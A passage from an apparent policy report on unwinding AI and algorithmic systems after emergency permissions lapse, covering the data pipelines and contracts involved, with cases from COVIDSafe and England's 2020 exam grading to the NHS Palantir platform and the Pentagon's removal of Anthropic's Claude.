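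The law set no fixed end date. *Privacy obligations regarding COVIDSafe and COVID app data*, guidance from the privacy regulator, the OAIC, explains that the health minister had to end data collection once satisfied that the app was no longer necessary or likely to be effective. The minister did so on 16 August 2022, seven months after state officials had last looked at the data. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023) describes the shutdown. The department removed the app from the app stores that day, and its own IT staff deleted the data within seven weeks. The regulator then checked the deletion and found that the department had met its duties. The legislation was repealed automatically in November, about 90 days after data collection ended, so the duty to delete still applied during the deletion. Other emergency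 laws could follow the same sequence, but stopping was easy mainly because nobody depended on the app.

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, normally pays for inpatient care only in a hospital. A pandemic waiver let approved hospitals treat some inpatients at home. The waiver lapsed on 1 October 2025, when Congress failed to renew it and the federal government shut down. The 419 participating hospitals had received about 60 days' notice, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital at home providers navigate complexities during government shutdown*.

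Hospitals had to discharge each Medicare patient or bring them back to a ward by the deadline. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scramble to discharge hospital-at-home patients* reports that the Mayo Clinic had about 30 such patients in three states, and that its Florida hospital was already at 110% of capacity. Saint Luke's in Kansas City stopped admitting patients to its programme on 26 September and had six left at the end. UMass Memorial closed its programme and moved the staff elsewhere in the medical centre.

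The lapse of the hospital-at-home waiver changed practice quickly because hospitals knew which patients were affected and had a deadline for each, and because Medicare stopped paying. *MLN Connects Newsletter for October 21, 2025* (2025), from Medicare's agency, CMS, shows that it was still holding back hospital-at-home claims three weeks later. The manual procedure, care on a ward, still existed, but some wards had no room, so the return was hard on hospitals. Most of the accounts come from programme managers who wanted the waiver back, and the accounts do not measure what happened to patients.

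The stop was also incomplete. Some hospitals continued to treat commercially insured patients at home where state law allowed it. Mass General Brigham moved to caring for people at home after a hospital stay, which did not need the waiver. Someone checking an AI permission should likewise look for a similar service that continues under a different legal basis. Congress eventually renewed the waiver through 2030, as Henry (2026) reports in *Lawmakers extend CMS hospital-at-home waiver for five years*.

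### England's exam grades in 2020

Withdrawing an algorithm doesn't restore the old procedure if people have changed how they work to supply the algorithm with data. When Covid-19 forced the UK exam boards to cancel A levels, the exams that most affect university places, the boards needed another way to grade students. England's regulator, Ofqual, oversaw the replacement. Teachers estimated a grade for each student and ranked all the students in each subject, with no ties. An algorithm then adjusted the grades using each school's past results.

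Students in many countries protested when the results came out in August. Within days the boards withdrew the adjusted grades and guaranteed that nobody would receive less than the teacher's estimate. By contrast, Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an organisation abandoned an algorithm already in use, it did not reconsider the earlier decisions.

Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Imprint*, studied the effects that remained after the grading algorithm was withdrawn in Bangladesh, where many students take British exams. They interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers. Every student's grade had risen or stayed the same, and most students were happy with the result. But the boards had not asked teachers to grade again from scratch. The final grades were the estimates teachers had produced alongside the compulsory ranking, which was required only for the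 algorithm. All the teachers said they would have graded differently without it. Ehsan and colleagues call this kind of lasting effect an "algorithmic imprint".

The teachers answered a hypothetical question, about a year or more after the event, and nobody regraded the students. The study therefore can't show how many grades the ranking changed, or whether it made them worse. It does show convincingly that the boards removed the calculation but kept the judgements that teachers had shaped to fit it. The boards had already cancelled the exams, which were the usual procedure.

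The benefits agency could make the same mistake. During the emergency, it might have told caseworkers to rate each claimant's reliability from 1 to 5 because the AI required a number. If that rating stays on the form after the permission expires, caseworkers will be deciding claims partly on something nobody used before. A checker can compare today's form with the last one from before the emergency and find out why each new box was added. Before the trial begins, the agency should remove any box that only the AI needed.

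## Data systems: undoing what was rebuilt around the AI

Removing a box from a form stops caseworkers from filling it in, but the old entries stay in the agency's records, where other computer systems may still act on them. The agency may also have stopped collecting the documents that caseworkers used to read. A checker therefore has to trace the data from the letters and forms that arrive to every system that uses the result.

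### How an AI changes a data pipeline

A data pipeline is a series of automatic steps that takes information from its source and delivers it to whoever needs it. Before the emergency, the benefits agency's pipeline worked like this:

1. Each night it collected new application forms, scanned letters and earnings figures from the tax office.
2. It matched each item to a claimant, put the dates into one format and rejected duplicates.
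3. It saved the results in the claimant's record.
4. It displayed the record to a caseworker and, once the caseworker had decided, sent the amount to the payment system.

When the agency introduced the AI, engineers changed the data pipeline to produce the numbers and categories it needed. The pipeline began turning a year of payslips into a single measure of how much a person's income varies, and a letter about a separation into a "yes" beside "household change". The agency then switched off the older feeds, including the one that put scanned letters on caseworkers' screens, because it saw no reason to pay for both.

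The claimant's record now includes the AI's fraud-risk score next to the date of birth. Other teams have found uses for the score. The payment system holds high-risk claims for a week, the debt team calls high-risk claimants first, and the local housing office receives a copy of the score every month.

Switching off the AI only stops new scores. The letters don't return to the screen, the old scores stay in the records, and the payment system still checks for a score. If its programmers set it to treat an empty score as zero, it will now class every new claimant as low risk and hold back no payments, without showing an error message.

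### Tracing what the AI touched

Tracing is easiest while the AI is still running, because engineers can watch the data move. Before changing anything, the agency should save a copy of the AI's outputs and logs. Otherwise the clean-up may destroy the only record of what the AI did.

The first task is to list every system that reads an AI output. Database logs show which programs have requested the scores. The logs should cover at least a year, since some reports run only annually. They miss anything that people copied out by hand, so it helps to create a fictitious claimant with an unusual score, such as 73.191, and search for that number in spreadsheets, reports and other teams' systems a month later. Bodies outside the agency have to check their own systems. The agency can also stop the scores for a day and see who complains, which IT staff call a scream test. This test won't reveal a system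 that treats a missing score as zero without raising an error.

The next task is to find records that store the AI's judgments as facts. A fraud score is easy to recognise, but "income: £1,140 a month" could be a figure from an employer or the AI's estimate from bank statements. Any field the agency added during the emergency is suspect. For older fields, the checker needs to know who or what wrote each value. If the system didn't record that, caseworkers can sample 100 values and look for the document that supports each one. They should also search the free-text notes, since staff may have pasted in the AI's summary under their own names.

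For each kind of AI judgment, the agency then has to choose what to do.

| Choice | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the value as the AI's | Someone may need it for an appeal, a court case or an audit | Other systems read the value and ignore the label |
| Recompute it from the original documents | The agency needs the information to decide or pay claims | It takes staff time, and the documents may be gone |
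| Delete it | Nobody needs it, either to decide a claim or to challenge a decision | Copies survive elsewhere, or a claimant loses evidence |

Recomputing everything is rarely possible. Suppose the AI's fraud scores marked 12,000 claims as high-risk, 5% of the 240,000 it decided. If 1% of all claims were fraudulent and the AI caught 60% of those, 1,440 of the marks would be right and the other 10,560 would be on the records of honest people. Investigating all 12,000 by hand, at 96 minutes each, would occupy all 60 caseworkers for two months. It would be better to move the scores to a restricted archive, where a claimant or a court can still get them, and delete them from the live records. An income figure, however, needs recomputing because the next decision depends on it.

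Australia could simply delete its COVIDSafe data because nobody would need the data to appeal against a refusal.

Old scores can also distort later decisions indirectly. Suppose 5% of claims contain an error in each of two districts, but the AI sent half of one district's claims for checking and a tenth of the other's. If the checks find every error, the records will show errors in 2.5% of claims in the first district and 0.5% in the second. A new AI trained on those records will treat the first district as five times as risky. Deleting the scores doesn't prevent this, because the distortion is in the check results. An agency that buys a replacement AI, or plans its own checks from past results, should compare only claims it picked at random for checking.

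### Restoring what a caseworker needs to see

The best guide to what caseworkers need is what they had on screen in the last month before the emergency. Old training slides and screenshots usually show what that was. For each item, the checker should find out whether the source still sends it, the pipeline still stores it, and the screen still displays it.

A feed from another body, such as the tax office, can take months to restart because that body may have closed its end and may want a new data-sharing agreement. Once the feed is back, the agency should run it alongside the AI's for a month and compare the incomes the two give for the same 1,000 claimants. Large differences will show where either feed is converting data wrongly.

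Some of the history may be impossible to recover. If the pipeline kept its measure of income variation but deleted the payslips, nobody can rebuild that year's records, and caseworkers will have to ask claimants for the payslips again when awards come up for renewal. The restored screen should leave out the AI's old scores and summaries, or show them only after the caseworker has entered a provisional decision.

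### Frimpong's account of AI debris

Victor Frimpong's *AI Debris* uses the term for everything an AI system leaves behind that still affects an institution. It divides this debris into six types and gives a question for identifying each.

| Type | What remains | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust | Are outsiders still sceptical of the institution, even if the system never affected them? |
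| Accountability | Repairs that nobody owns | Can the institution name who is responsible for putting things right today? |
| Capability | Lost skill | Could staff do the old task competently today without the system? |
| Data | Mislabelled or distorted records | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Procedural | Routines that rely on the system's outputs | Does the workflow still assume that the outputs exist? |
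| Equity | Harm that nobody has remedied | Do particular people still suffer from its past decisions? |

The most useful distinction here is between data debris and procedural debris. The high-risk mark on a claimant's record is data debris, and the rule that holds such claims for a week is procedural debris. If only the marks are deleted, the rule will still act on any new score entered in that field, and if only the rule is deleted, other teams can still use the marks. Some debris is both, such as the rankings that teachers in England made for a grading algorithm, which kept shaping students' grades after the algorithm was abandoned.

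Frimpong also proposes a checklist for withdrawing an AI system, numbered from 0 to 12:

| Step | Task | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Define what triggers withdrawal | Signed authorisation |
| 1 | Freeze the record of what the system did | Archived outputs, decision logs, data snapshots |
| 2 | Document what the system was for and how people used it | Intended-use statement, list of users |
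| 3 | Review failures and near misses | Incident register, counts of false alarms |
| 4 | Audit the data for contamination | Report on where data came from, dataset version history |
| 5 | Find workflows that still assume the system | Procedures from before and after |
| 6 | Assess staff's judgment | Interviews, training gaps |
| 7 | Assess lost trust and exclusion | Complaints, feedback |
| 8 | Let people challenge past decisions | Appeals channel, timetable |
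| 9 | Assign responsibility for remaining risks | Named officer |
| 10 | Make the corrections | Register of actions and their progress |
| 11 | Tell the public what failed and what changed | Public notice |
| 12 | Record the lessons | Review, revised purchasing terms |

Steps 1 and 4 correspond to saving the outputs and searching the records. The checklist has no separate step for restarting the feeds that the agency switched off, but an agency needs one to return decisions to people. The checklist also doesn't call for naming a responsible officer until step 9. An agency would do better to name that officer at the start, because someone has to be responsible for the earlier steps.

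Frimpong admits that organisations have little reason to follow the checklist voluntarily, since it asks them to collect the evidence most likely to be used against them. He expects it to work only if regulators or large buyers require it and the law protects people who report failures in good faith, as it does in aviation. A legislature granting emergency permission is well placed to require the checklist, because it can make the steps a condition of the permission before any agency has something to hide.

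The paper is conceptual and doesn't report anyone using the checklist. Frimpong supports the six types with two illustrative cases. He uses Amazon's experimental recruiting tool to illustrate procedural, capability and equity debris. Between 2014 and 2017, the tool gave job applicants one to five stars. It had learned from a decade of mostly male hires, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Reporters established why Amazon dropped it, but nobody has published an account of how its recruiters worked afterwards, and Frimpong says that any lasting influence on them is an inference. He uses the Dutch childcare benefits affair to document equity, legitimacy and accountability debris. Neither case documents data debris, so the paper offers a plausible mechanism for that type but no example. Both systems were also failures, whereas an emergency AI may have worked well.

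### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax office, which also paid childcare benefit, used a self-learning algorithm to pick out benefit applications that might be fraudulent. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk and disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. According to a 2020 parliamentary inquiry and an Amnesty International report that Frimpong cites, the tax office wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. The inquiry found that the office had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law.

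The effects outlasted the algorithm by years. Families went into debt or bankruptcy, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Youth-protection services removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though that count may include children they would have removed anyway.

The algorithm selected applications for officials to examine without telling them why. The tax office then applied an all-or-nothing rule under which a family could lose its whole benefit over a small mistake. Both steps contributed to the debts, so correcting the risk scores would not have cancelled them. An agency tracing an AI's judgments also has to identify the payments it demanded because of them, including debts it has passed to collectors.

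Another system at the same tax office, the fraud register FSV, is better evidence of what happens when suspicions stay in the records. It held the names of about 270,000 people by the time the office shut it down in February 2020. The Dutch data protection authority fined the office €3.7 million in 2022, finding that it had no legal basis for the register and that entries were inaccurate, out of date and kept too long. FSV was not an AI system, so it can't show how AI scores in particular persist. But a caseworker who reads "possible fraud" on a record will probably treat the label the same way whether a colleague or a program put it there.

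### The NHS COVID-19 data store

A data platform at England's National Health Service (NHS) is an example of what can happen to a data system when the emergency permission behind it expires. The platform is not an AI that decides cases, so there was no decision to return to people.

In March 2020 the health secretary issued notices under 2002 regulations requiring NHS bodies, family doctors and councils to share confidential patient information for dealing with Covid-19. Normally they would have needed the patient's consent or another specific legal basis. NHS England, which runs the service, built a COVID-19 data store to combine information such as hospital admissions and bed numbers. It ran on software from Palantir, a US data company, whose first contract lasted three months and cost £1. Officials said at the launch that they would close the store when the pandemic ended.

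The legal permission and the software contracts then went separate ways.

| Date | Emergency notices | Contracts with Palantir |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Begin | Three months for £1 |
| December 2020 | In force, after renewals | Two years for about £23 million |
| 30 June 2022 | Expire | The two-year contract continues |
| June 2023 | None | About £25 million to move existing work to a future platform |
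| November 2023 | None | Federated Data Platform, up to £330 million over seven years |
| November 2026 | None | Extension to March 2029 |

Once the notices expired, anyone who wanted to keep using confidential data after June 2022 had to find another legal basis. But expiry did not require NHS England to stop using the software or dismantle what it had built in it. Checking only the notices would show that the temporary permission ended on time, but not whether the software was still in use.

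Palantir leads a group of companies that supplies the Federated Data Platform. According to Powell's (2026) House of Commons Library briefing, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, the platform sits on top of an organisation's existing datasets and gives staff a single view of them, for example to schedule operations. Each participating hospital trust has its own version and is legally responsible for the data in it, and NHS England runs a national version.

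This design should make leaving easier than it would be for the benefits agency, provided the trusts have kept their older record systems working underneath. They would lose the links between systems and whatever they had built on the platform, but not their records. The national version may be harder to undo. In its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request*, NHS England explains that three Palantir engineers have administrator-level access to one part of the system, NDIT, which they support around the clock. NHS England remains legally in charge of the data and controls this access. But if none of its own staff have the same rights and knowledge, it would need Palantir's help to trace which parts of the system read which data.

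A minister told Parliament on 4 June 2026 that no live product on the platform involved automated decision-making (UK Parliament, 2026). The platform does include AI. Another minister's answer in August, UK Parliament's *NHS* (2026), describes tools that summarise information, support workflows and help engineers build data pipelines. It links to one that helps write discharge summaries, the notes that record a patient's hospital stay. Both answers can be true, because drafting a summary is not making a decision. But the summary goes into the patient's record, and the next doctor may rely on it, so a hospital that later dropped the tool would need to know which summaries were drafted with it.

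### Why NHS England kept the platform

NHS England's main argument is that the platform works. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), a minister said in April 2026 that the platform had exceeded every target since it went live in March 2024. The government's project reviewers rated it "Green" in July 2025, a grade that only 14% of major programmes received. Digital Health's *FDP 'here to stay' says Patel as Palantir contract faces review* reports that 170 trusts had signed up, 139 were using it and 137 reported benefits.

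Critics dispute those benefits. Good Law Project, which campaigns against the contract, reports in *WIN* (2026) that freedom of information requests showed 29 trusts listed as benefiting had not used the system at all. If all of them were among the 137, that would be about a fifth. The group also points out that the health minister, James Frith, repeated to MPs a figure that the official statistics regulator had called misleading. By its count, more than 60,000 people had opted out of medical research over privacy concerns by September 2026. These opt-outs resemble legitimacy debris, except that the system is still running.

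Two parliamentary committees had recommended letting the contract lapse in March 2027, when its first three years end. On 16 November 2026 Frith announced a two-year extension instead. The government gave continuity of care as its reason, according to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026), who writes for the campaign group Foxglove, cites a *Financial Times* report that a review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty objects that the contract already obliges the company to support a handover.

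The practical argument is serious because hospitals that schedule operations through the platform can't drop it overnight. But the contract had included the March 2027 break from the start. NHS England could have had a replacement ready, or at least tested how trusts would manage without the platform. Waiting until the last months made an extension much harder to refuse.

Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027, emphasising open standards, and expects the process to take 18 months. Frith didn't say whether Palantir may bid. If the process starts in July 2027, it would end around January 2029, three months before the contract does. If it starts after September, it would end after the contract does. The contract can be extended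 to a total of seven years, so if the replacement is late, ministers could keep Palantir until March 2031.

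## Contracts: ending the supplier relationship without only changing supplier

NHS England's contracts with Palantir outlasted the pandemic notices. An agency that wants people to decide cases again has to deal with its contract separately from the law. The easiest way to end the relationship with a supplier is to sign a similar contract with another company, but that leaves the decisions with an AI.

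### Why a contract outlasts the permission

AI contracts often run for a fixed term. Suppliers spend a lot at the start to connect a system to an agency's records, and a long term lets them recover the money. The invented benefits agency signed a three-year contract and still owes two years of fees for a system that is no longer allowed to decide anything. It could have asked for a clause ending the contract without penalty on the day the permission expired. The supplier would probably have charged more for that, but the agency would have known the price before signing.

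Many contracts also set a minimum spend. Suppose the agency pays £3 a claim and has promised to pay for at least 15,000 claims a month. While the AI handles all 24,000 claims, the monthly bill is £72,000. If the agency switches the AI off, the bill falls only to £45,000. The £27,000 it saves would pay for a small fraction of the 180 extra caseworkers it needs.

Governments often buy emergency systems without competition. EU procurement law allows this in cases of extreme urgency that the buyer could not have foreseen, and only as far as strictly necessary. US law limits an urgent contract to the time the agency needs to meet the emergency and hold a competition, and to one year unless the agency head finds exceptional circumstances. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) found that public bodies had awarded £10.5 billion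 of pandemic contracts without a competitive tender by the end of July 2020. Buying this way is fast, but when the contract ends, no rival supplier has studied the work, and officials in a hurry may not have negotiated exit terms.

If nothing else is ready when the contract runs out, the agency will probably extend it for a few months. But a competition for a new supplier can take longer than that, and replacing the AI with trained caseworkers would take the benefits agency about a year. A checker should look in the extension for tasks with dates, such as hiring 30 people by June or running a trial without the AI in September. If there are none, the agency will probably be in much the same position when the extension ends and will need another.

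### Terms to look for

The checker should find out who may end the contract, how much notice they must give and what it will cost. US federal agencies can normally end a contract for their own convenience, paying for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping. Elsewhere an agency may have only the rights it negotiated, and a right to end the contract if the supplier fails to meet its obligations doesn't help when the supplier has met them. Some contracts renew automatically unless the customer objects months ahead, so the deadline for objecting may fall well before the permission expires.

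The GDPR obliges a company that handles personal data for someone else to delete or return it when the service ends, as the customer chooses. It doesn't specify the format, and a file that another AI can load may be useless to a caseworker. The contract should require the supplier to hand over the original documents, the AI's answer on each claim and the logs, all in a form that ordinary software can open. It should also stop the supplier from deleting any of this before the last appeal ends. An agency can test this long before it leaves the supplier by asking for an export of 100 claims and giving it to a caseworker who has no access to the supplier's software.

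The contract should also say how long the supplier must help after the agency gives notice, and at what hourly rate. Suppliers tend to understand this duty as helping the next supplier, but an agency returning work to people mainly needs a full list of the steps the system performs, so that staff don't miss one, as the Finnish accountants did.

Agencies can easily overlook who owns the configurations, which are the settings, thresholds, written instructions and letter templates that adapt a general product to their work. If an agency's manual is out of date, the configurations may contain the only current version of its decision rules. If the supplier also owns them, the agency can lose those rules when it stops using the software.

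The contract should also list every other company whose AI the product uses and require the supplier to report changes. Otherwise an agency may cancel one contract while the same AI model keeps running inside another product it uses.

### Rules on exit plans and switching

Some current laws and guidance make it easier to switch suppliers or require an exit plan, which is a written and tested arrangement for leaving a supplier without stopping the service. The strictest is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires a firm to have an exit strategy for any outside IT service that supports a critical or important function, so that it can leave without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or harming the service to its clients. The firm must put the plan in writing,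 test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. Under Article 30, the contract must set a transition period during which the supplier continues to provide the service.

The EU Data Act has made switching between cloud services easier since September 2025. An AI system that an agency rents over the internet would normally count as a cloud service. The supplier can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and it must keep the data available for at least 30 days after that. From 12 January 2027 suppliers may not charge for switching. They may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so the Act might not free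 the benefits agency from its two years of fees.

These periods determine when an agency has to act. If the emergency law ends on 31 March, the benefits agency must give notice by the end of December to leave the contract in time. If the supplier needs the full seven months, the agency must give notice by the end of the previous June, when the law is three months old.

The Data Act also has gaps that matter for emergency AI. The customer may take its data and any digital assets it has a right to use independently of the contract, but the supplier can keep its own trade secrets and intellectual property. Whether the agency gets its configurations may therefore depend on the contract. The Act relaxes several duties, including the ban on switching charges, for services built mostly to one customer's needs, as many emergency systems may be.

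In memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to avoid depending on a single AI vendor. Their contracts should provide for knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear licensing rights and transparent pricing. The memorandum excludes national security systems.

All these rules address dependence on a supplier. DORA's option of bringing a service in-house comes closest to returning decisions to people, but a bank could also use it to replace a rented AI with its own. A legislature could copy Article 28 into an emergency law and require the exit plan to show how staff would decide cases without AI.

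### Do tested plans work?

There is little public evidence, partly because DORA doesn't oblige firms to publish their test results. One well-documented exit, by the British bank TSB, was a failure. TSB ran on computer systems belonging to Lloyds, its former owner, and in April 2018 it moved its customers to a platform built by its new owner's IT company. TSB controlled the timing and had already postponed the move once. British regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. They found that the data had moved successfully but that the new platform immediately had technical failures. These affected all of TSB's branches and a large share of its 5.2 million customers, and the bank did not return to normal until December 2018.

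TSB was moving from one IT system to another, and its staff did the same jobs before and after. An agency handing decisions back to people also has to change the work, so it would learn little from a test that only shows the data can leave the supplier.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of a government removing an AI system its staff relied on. The government withdrew a supplier but left the military's general permission to use AI unchanged, and no emergency power expired. Still, the department had to do much of what an agency would have to do after expiry, by a deadline and during a war.

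US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude ran on classified networks through partner companies, including Palantir.

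In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that operate without human control.

The department held that the law and the military should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that no vendor should have a veto. It argued that the uses that worried Anthropic were already illegal. It also said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or taking people out of targeting decisions, as Ma (2026) reports in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*.

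Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered several times to help remove Claude if the department preferred another vendor.

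On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. It refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon that were already using it six months to do so. The same day Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to firms linked to foreign adversaries.

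Anthropic sued in two courts, under different statutes, and the results conflict. On 27 August the court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a proper hearing and had no legal basis for the designation. The court also said the department was free to choose its AI vendor, so a victory for Anthropic would not oblige the military to use Claude.

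On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the designation was a pretext and would threaten all defence contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that a rehearing was likely.

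### Removing Claude

In his announcement, Hegseth instructed Anthropic to continue providing its services to the department in the meantime, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was requiring it to supply Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using the model. Anthropic had already offered to help with the handover, but an agency that parts with a supplier on bad terms may get only the help that the contract guarantees.

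Ticong (2026) reports in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran. A source quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* said Claude's main task was to sift and summarise large amounts of intelligence reports and pick out relevant information. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, estimated that it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

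The deadline then moved twice, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes:

| Instruction | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| First memo from the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Second memo from Davies, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

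The two memos are nearly identical, but the later one no longer calls Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo, though the order is less than a page long. That left it about four months to remove the software.

The March memo allowed exemptions beyond the deadline. Only Davies could grant them, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical national security work with no viable alternative, and the unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) quotes a contracts lawyer, Franklin Turner, who expected a flurry of requests. News reports do not give the number of exemptions that Davies granted. The list of exemptions would be among the most useful documents for a checker, because it would identify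 the work that the department thought it could not do without Claude.

Contractors had a harder task. They had to certify that they had stopped using Anthropic's products on defence work, but they may not know which of their tools rely on Claude, because software companies build on one another's products. In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to search all their systems, report the results themselves through an online form by 1 August, and finish the removal by 1 September.

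### Why users resisted

A Reuters report in Air Force Times describes staff and contractors who thought Claude was better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up. Some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and the company would settle. Another official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

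Switching suppliers meant losing the AI agents that developers had built to search large amounts of data, as well as the supplier's product. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gives the military intelligence analysis and helps it choose targets, contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Anthropic's coding tool. One source expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. A contract should cover these configurations, though owning them may not be enough if they work well only with the old model.

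Replacing the model was simple, according to a source close to Palantir in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The slow parts were removing each connection and getting security approval for the replacement. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies the government, told Reuters that recertifying an existing system with a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The department reported that it had finished in a little over seven months. Either the estimate was too high for this case or the department shortened its reviews, and the public record doesn't show which.

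### Checking the official account

Four accounts from the autumn are hard to fit together:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering | About 90% of the work had moved; all of the Maven work had moved "months ago"; the rest would follow by the end of the month |
| Early October | The BBC's sources | The military was still using Claude, including in operations against Iran |
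| By 12 October | The department | It had stopped using Anthropic's products |
| By 14 October | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer | The Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models, and the change had not disrupted operations |

Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports Michael's remarks. A Taiwanese article by 吳 (2026), *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, reports the BBC's findings and the department's confirmation. It describes Claude as deeply embedded in the military's main intelligence and data systems, where it helped sort satellite and drone images and identify possible targets. That description fits Maven, which Michael had declared finished weeks before.

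The BBC's sources were anonymous, and both accounts could be partly true. Michael may have meant that the new models were in place, while some users still had access to the old one. Even so, a checker who ended the Maven review after his remarks would probably have been wrong to do so. The disagreement is about a date, which matters because it determines whether use under an emergency permission was lawful.

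The figure of 90% is also hard to interpret, because Michael did not explain what he was counting. If a department had nine systems with 100 users each and one with 5,000, moving the nine small ones would move 90% of its systems but only 15% of its users. The last tenth of a removal is also likely to be the hardest, since people put off the systems they depend on most.

Sankar's assurance, which Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, adds little. Palantir knows Maven better than almost anyone, but it sells the system to the military, so it has an interest in showing that the change went smoothly. Anthropic could not have checked the assurance either. The California court treated it as undisputed that the company could not directly see how the department used its model.

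An independent check would need someone with the right security clearance and no stake in the result, such as the department's inspector general. The inspector would not have to judge the dispute, only look for accounts that still have access to Claude and, as with the French cameras, check the logs and invoices.

### Where the work went

OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The department now has contracts for those networks with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and all three accept the "all lawful uses" clause. OpenAI says its contract still rules out mass domestic surveillance, as well as autonomous direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control. Critics consider those limits looser than the ones Anthropic wanted.

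This replaced one supplier with others. Claude had summarised intelligence and helped to identify targets, and other companies' models took over those tasks. In the one clear exception, reported by Reuters, an official complained that staff were in some cases searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Hegseth had promised a transition to a "more patriotic service", and officials did not present Claude's removal as a return of work to people.

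How much Claude decided before it was replaced is uncertain. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told *Scientific American* that it worked more like a chatbot on top of other software and had no connection to weapons. But Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. He said that a person remained in the loop while AI did analysis that used to take days. At that volume, the AI may have shaped which targets people considered. It is not public how closely anyone examined each one. The models that replaced Claude have probably taken over whatever share of those decisions it had.

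Changing supplier can weaken human checks for a time. Kahn, who studies how people over-rely on machines, explains that operators learn a particular model's faults by trial and error. After a switch from Claude, they keep looking for its mistakes while the new model makes different ones. An agency that changes supplier should therefore repeat its tests of how often staff catch wrong answers, because the earlier results apply to a system it no longer uses.

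Michael concluded from the episode that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Having several models protects a department if it loses one company or if a company falls behind, and it strengthens the department's position when a contract ends, but it does not reduce dependence on AI. In September, Michael reported that Maven's users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He did not mention any trial in which analysts had worked without a model.

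## Judging lock-in and choosing what to do

An agency that keeps using its AI after the emergency may be stuck with it, or may have found that the AI does the job better than caseworkers did. An inspector would see the same contract and the same letters in both cases. Legislators need to know the reason, because an agency that prefers the AI needs an ordinary law to authorise it, while an agency that is stuck needs money and time to stop using it.

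### The test

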